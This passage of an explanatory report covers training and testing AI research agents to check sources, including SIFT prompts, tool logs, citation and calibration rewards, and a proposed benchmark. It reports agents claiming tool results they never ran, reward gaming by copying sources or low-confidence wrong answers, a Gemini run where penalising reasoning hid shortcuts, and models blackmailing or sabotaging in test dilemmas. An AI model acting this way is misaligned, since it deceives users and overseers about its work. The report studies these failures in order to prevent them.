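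The software that runs an agent sometimes contributes to invented results. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These were mostly older models. In nearly all the cases examined from commercial models, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message, and the test software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. A developer can fix that by making the software run the tool first.

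Unlike overconfidence, a false claim about a check can be caught without knowing the right answer, because the agent's log shows whether the check took place. The safest approach is for software to fill in the "what the agent checked" part of a provenance statement from the log and block any sentence that mentions a search missing from the log. The log should also record how much of each page or file the agent read. In Smyth and colleagues' test, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines.

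## Training and instructing agents to check sources

When a log shows that an agent skipped a check, a developer can get the agent to run it by writing it into the agent's instructions, building better tools, or training the model. Instructions cost almost nothing, while training can be very expensive. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used 27,000 hours of GPU time for the final training run of *DR Tulu*, a small research agent.

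### SIFT and the prompts based on it

Mike Caulfield, an information literacy specialist, developed SIFT to replace the long checklists that students used for judging websites. It has four moves:

1. Stop before reacting to the item.
2. Investigate the source.
3. Find better coverage.
4. Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.

The method draws on Stanford research into professional fact-checkers, who judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes the principle as doing before thinking, or finding out where something came from before judging it. This order also suits language models, because they can write a plausible assessment of a page without looking anything up.

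The project's page, *SIFT*, also lists studies with disappointing results. Searching for other coverage can backfire when low-quality pages dominate the search results. In a study of American seventh and eighth graders, lessons in the method hardly helped, or made the pupils more sceptical of all news, true or false. Similarly, an agent could accept a false caption that several websites repeat, or attach a warning to every source.

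Caulfield, in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, published a set of instructions for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model. Four of its rules bear directly on where a source came from:

| Rule | What the model has to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Photo archives | Search collections such as Getty, Alamy and the Library of Congress for a well-captioned version of any uploaded photograph, and link to a match so that the user can compare them | A resident's snapshot like Ruth Hale's is unlikely to be there |
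| Provenance first | Put the item's origin at the top of the summary | The model may have found only a copy |
| Admitting what it can't see | Describe the picture before interpreting it, and hedge about unclear details | A model that misreads a detail may not notice |
| Another round | On request, look for one source that disagrees with the majority, one that agrees and one with a completely different answer | The new sources may be copies of the old ones |

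In Eastmere, the last rule would have required an agent with twelve pages that all put the water at two metres to look for a different figure. The agent might then have found the river authority's figure of 1.4 metres.

A second prompt, Deep Background, shortens the method to fit ChatGPT's limit on instructions. *Deep Background GPT Released* explains that this meant cutting the instructions from about 3,300 words to 1,100 and removing all those for analysing images. The tool can still read the text in a screenshot but no longer traces pictures, so it would not suit the flood photograph. Caulfield also warns that the error rate is very low with OpenAI's o3 model but substantial with other models. If so, the instructions mostly get a model to use abilities it already has.

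The evidence for both prompts comes mainly from Caulfield's own testing. Caulfield ran the Toolbox on nearly 1,000 prompts, checked every line of the output for about 150 of them, and judged its summaries better than the alternatives on more than 500 items. But Caulfield also wrote the instructions, and the announcement includes no scores for the same model without them, so the tests can't show how much the instructions added. Both models are also now old.

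### Two small changes with a controlled comparison

Hirsch and colleagues traced most of the errors in Nvidia's AI-Q system to its orchestrator agent. They then compared versions of the system with and without an added sentence in that agent's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

In another version, Hirsch and colleagues left the prompt alone and changed what the orchestrator read. It normally works from the researcher agent's error-prone notes. They replaced these with passages each copied directly from a single web page, because only 3.8% of such passages contained a mistake. They ran all three versions on 50 research tasks.

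| | Original | Added sentence | Copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | 64.5% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Citations that supported their sentence | 87.6% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| Report quality score | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.4 |

Each change improved the citations but had no clear effect on quality. The standard errors in the first row are between three and four points, so a gain of five could be partly luck. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than these errors suggest, because every version used the same tasks. Hirsch and colleagues didn't test the two changes together.

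Neither change would have helped with the flood photograph, because both make an agent cite what it has read, and the agent in Eastmere had already done that. It needed an instruction to find out when the picture was taken and a tool for doing so.

### Tools that no prompt can supply

An instruction to search photo archives doesn't give a model any way to match pixels. Without a tool for that, a model may search for a description of the picture or claim an image search it never ran, as chatbots did in the Tow Center's photo test. An agent that checks sources needs at least these tools:

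| Tool | What goes in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| Image matching | An image file, or part of one | Pages with copies, the matching images themselves, any dates, and the names of the indexes searched |
| Archive lookup | A web address and, if useful, a date | A list of captures, with separate capture dates for embedded pictures, and different messages for "no capture", "site excluded" and "no response" |
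| Log of calls | Nothing from the model; software records each call | The request, the time, the result, and how much of it the agent read |

An agent can also use the log to catch some errors before it delivers a report. In their evaluation, Hirsch and colleagues used the log to discard any cited address that the system had never retrieved. The same filter would stop a working agent from citing invented addresses, though not from citing a real page for something the page doesn't contain.

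An agent that has a tool won't necessarily learn to use it well. Shao and colleagues found that their agent kept improving during training even when one of its tools consistently returned errors. They reasonably present this as evidence that the training is robust, but it also means that the agent could earn higher scores without that tool. A developer who wants an agent to learn archive lookup should include training tasks that require it.

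### Learning from worked investigations

The most direct way to train a habit is to show the model complete investigations, including the searches, the pages opened and the reasoning between them. Shao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

1. They collected questions from real users and from existing test collections.
2. GPT-5 worked through each question with search tools.
3. A program kept the investigations that followed the required format. For short questions, the answer also had to be correct.
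4. The small model learned to imitate the remaining 16,000 investigations.
5. It then practised on about 9,000 further questions by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The untrained model averaged 31.9 on four tests of long research answers. Its average rose to 53.9 after training on the worked examples and to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Reinforcement learning alone also helped, but less than when the model first trained on just 5% of the worked examples. That is about 800 investigations, which a group of experienced fact-checkers could plausibly write.

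These scores measure the quality of reports and, in some tests, whether the citations support them, but not whether the agent dated its sources correctly. Neither of the program's two filters tested for that, so the small model could have learned careless habits from GPT-5 along with good ones.

Worked examples for source checking would look more like Bellingcat's search for the date of the Istanbul photograph. They should state the limit each clue sets and the assumptions behind that limit. They should also include searches that found nothing and investigations that ended without an answer. A filter that keeps only correct answers would discard those unanswered investigations unless the developer counts "can't be determined" as correct when it is the right answer.

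### Training on credibility and metadata

Researchers have also tried to teach models which sources to trust. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that simply labelling each document's credibility in the prompt had a limited effect, even on ChatGPT. The researchers then trained models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents and explanations that took the labels into account. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses reliability to guide a model's reasoning, and tests the method by adding one low-credibility document to the evidence for each question.

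Another approach is to reorder the search results before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a score for the type of source to the usual measure of relevance. In a collection of 120 health documents, this reduced how often the search returned planted low-credibility documents. But each planted document had a label that correctly gave its source type. A forged guideline labelled as a clinical guideline would have moved up the ranking.

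Credibility scores wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Eastmere either. The *Courier* is a respectable local paper, so its page would have scored well, and the high score might have made the model more confident in the wrong date. Choosing good sources is still worth teaching. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that models invent fewer references as they improve, but that making them larger doesn't solve the problem of finding trustworthy sources.

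*The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, suggests that one reason models find checking sources hard is that they often see one document at a time during training, so they get little practice in comparing accounts of the same subject. Showing them where each document came from might help. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. The model needed less training data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that models learned faster with full addresses.

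Faster learning isn't the same as better judgement of sources, though. The first study replaced the addresses with scrambled codes and concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. That might help a model notice that two pages share a publisher, but it wouldn't show who first made a claim. A developer could add publication dates in the same way, but many dates on web pages are wrong.

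### Rewards for citations

Reinforcement learning can also reward good citations directly. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the paper that should be cited at a given point in a scientific text. The model gets five actions to search and read, then must choose a paper it retrieved. It makes eight attempts at each passage, and only successful attempts earn the reward. The search results exclude the paper that contains the passage, so the model can't copy the answer from that paper's bibliography.

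Requiring the model to choose a paper retrieved from an index prevents it from inventing a reference, as long as the index lists only real works. But only the paper the human author cited counts as correct. If that author cited a review instead of the original experiment, the model has to choose the review too.

Longer reports need a more complicated reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights citation support at 0.6 and citation structure at 0.4. A report whose citations are perfectly structured but don't support the text would therefore still earn 0.4 of the citation reward. The AI judge is also instructed to count a statement as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. The agent's sentence about the flood photograph was mostly accurate, so it might get full marks despite the wrong date. A reward for source checking should score the date and the author separately.

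*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards an agent for identifying the people or things that lead to its answer and for citing evidence that connects them. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better research reports than several agents trained on private data, according to an AI judge. The method also suits tracing claims. In Eastmere, the agent could earn credit for each step from the news portal to the agency, the mayor's statement and the gauge record.

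An agent trained with a badly chosen reward learns the wrong habit. If each citation earned a point, an agent would earn eleven points for citing the eleven copies of the agency's report, even though the copies add no evidence. If the judge preferred a confident tone, "taken on 14 October 2026" would score higher than an honest range of dates. An agent can exploit even a reward for accurate citations by copying its sources word for word. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by having a model compare several attempts during training and write new scoring rules, including penalties for such tricks.

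The separate citation reward made little difference. Continuing the same training run with and without it produced comparable performance, probably because the other scoring rules already rewarded well-supported answers. A single general set of scoring rules also worked poorly. In a shorter experiment, it raised the score on a science test that grades citations from 73.4 to 80.6 but lowered the scores on the other three tests, leaving the average almost unchanged. Rules written for each question after a web search raised the average by two points.

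### A reward for honest confidence

The usual reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns as little as being wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and subtract the squared gap between this confidence and the outcome:

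reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The subtracted part is the Brier score for that one answer.

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The average reward for stating confidence *q* is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. When it does, its average reward is *p*², so it also does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

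In the flood case, the agent thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the photograph shows the flood of February 2020:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence don't work here. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model could avoid it by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. For example, under a logarithmic version of the reward, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0. With the squared gap, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average.

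Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that normally require two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked enough evidence, as an agent checking sources does. With the usual reward, accuracy was 63.0% and the calibration error was 37 percentage points, about what a model would get by always claiming to be certain. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 3 points.

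The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 40 points for the untrained model, 46 after training with the usual reward and 21 with the new reward. An agent trained on quiz questions could therefore still be badly calibrated about the dates of photographs, so a developer should train and test it on dating photographs too.

The reward also gives a model no reason to abstain. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward for answering is never below zero. So if declining earns zero, answering is always at least as good on average, however weak the evidence. For source checking, a developer can include "can't be determined" among the possible answers and score it as correct when the evidence is insufficient.

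### What punishing "I did not check" would teach

An accident at Google suggests that lowering an agent's reward whenever its report admits to a missing check could backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning.

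According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training. But solutions with features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

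If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed shortcuts fell only from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46.

The run was small, wasn't part of any production model and had nothing to do with checking sources. Still, an agent faces a similar choice if its reward falls when it writes "I did not check a web archive". It can do the extra work of running the check, or it can avoid that work by leaving out the sentence or claiming to have checked.

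A developer can avoid this by taking the penalty from the log. In an invented scheme for a check that the task requires, the scores might be:

| What the agent did | A judge that reads only the report | Software that also reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the check and reported the result | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped it and admitted this | −1 | −1 |
| Skipped it and didn't mention it | 0 | −2 |
| Skipped it and claimed to have run it | 0 | −4 |

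Admitting the gap is the worst option under the first kind of scoring. Under the second, running the check is best, but an agent that skipped it still scores higher if it admits this. The software scores the agent's actions and final report, not its reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Whether training on narrow cases carries over

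An agent trained on thousands of old flood photographs with new dates may get very good at spotting them and remain just as easy to fool with a forged letter. The closest thing to a test of this problem comes from a different area. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it might blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach a goal.

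Training a model on about 10,000 conversations very similar to the test, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the conversations also showed the AI explaining its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, worked just as well. It had about 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 million in the largest set of near-copies of the test. The model trained on it also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on the near-copies didn't improve such audits, so it made the original test a poorer guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

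The quality of the training examples mattered. An AI model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no special training.

These experiments concern a model's conduct, and a skill such as dating photographs may transfer differently. But they suggest that worked investigations should explain the reason for each step. An example that explains why an upload date shows only the latest date a photograph could have been taken teaches more than one that ends with "the photograph is from 2020". The same applies to examples involving a copied news report or a scanned leaflet. Examples should also vary the kind of source and the kind of mistake.

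### A test for source checking

To find out whether any of this works, a developer needs sources whose history is known. Photographers, newspapers and archives could supply items from their own records, preferably ones that they have never put online, so that a model can't recall the answers. The test would then work as follows:

1. For each item, record the true date, the author and the status, such as genuine, altered, forged or miscaptioned.
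2. Build a closed collection of web pages, image matches and archive captures around it. The agent searches this collection instead of the live web, which changes and might reveal the answer.
3. Pair accurate descriptions with false ones. Hale's photograph would appear once with the caption "9 February 2020" and once with "14 October 2026".
4. Make some items undecidable by removing the decisive evidence, such as Hale's post and every early copy. Two people should check that the rest really is insufficient, and drop the item if they disagree.
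5. Make some tool calls fail, to see whether the agent reports the failure or writes that it found nothing.
6. Ask for a date range, an author, a status, a confidence for each, and a list of the checks performed.

With 200 accurately described items, 200 falsely described ones and 100 undecidable ones, an agent that accepted every description would get 40% of its verdicts right, as would an agent that rejected every description. An agent that always answered "can't be determined" would get 20% right.

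The developer should report three results separately, because a single total could let good guesses make up for false claims about the work:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct authors and statuses, and the interval score for dates |
| Calibration | Brier score and calibration error, plus a comparison of the agent's abstentions with random ones at the same rate |
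| Truthful reporting | Share of claimed checks that appear in the log, and share of skipped or failed checks that the agent disclosed |

Five hundred items would be enough for a useful overall score, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points at 80% accuracy. The 100 undecidable items would give a less precise one. If the agent correctly declined on half of them, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

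The developer could measure what each step contributes by running the same model with no special instructions, with instructions like Caulfield's, with added tools and after training. The training examples should completely exclude at least one kind of item, such as forged letters. If the trained agent improves on miscaptioned photographs but not on the letters, it has learned to catch one kind of mistake and needs more varied examples.
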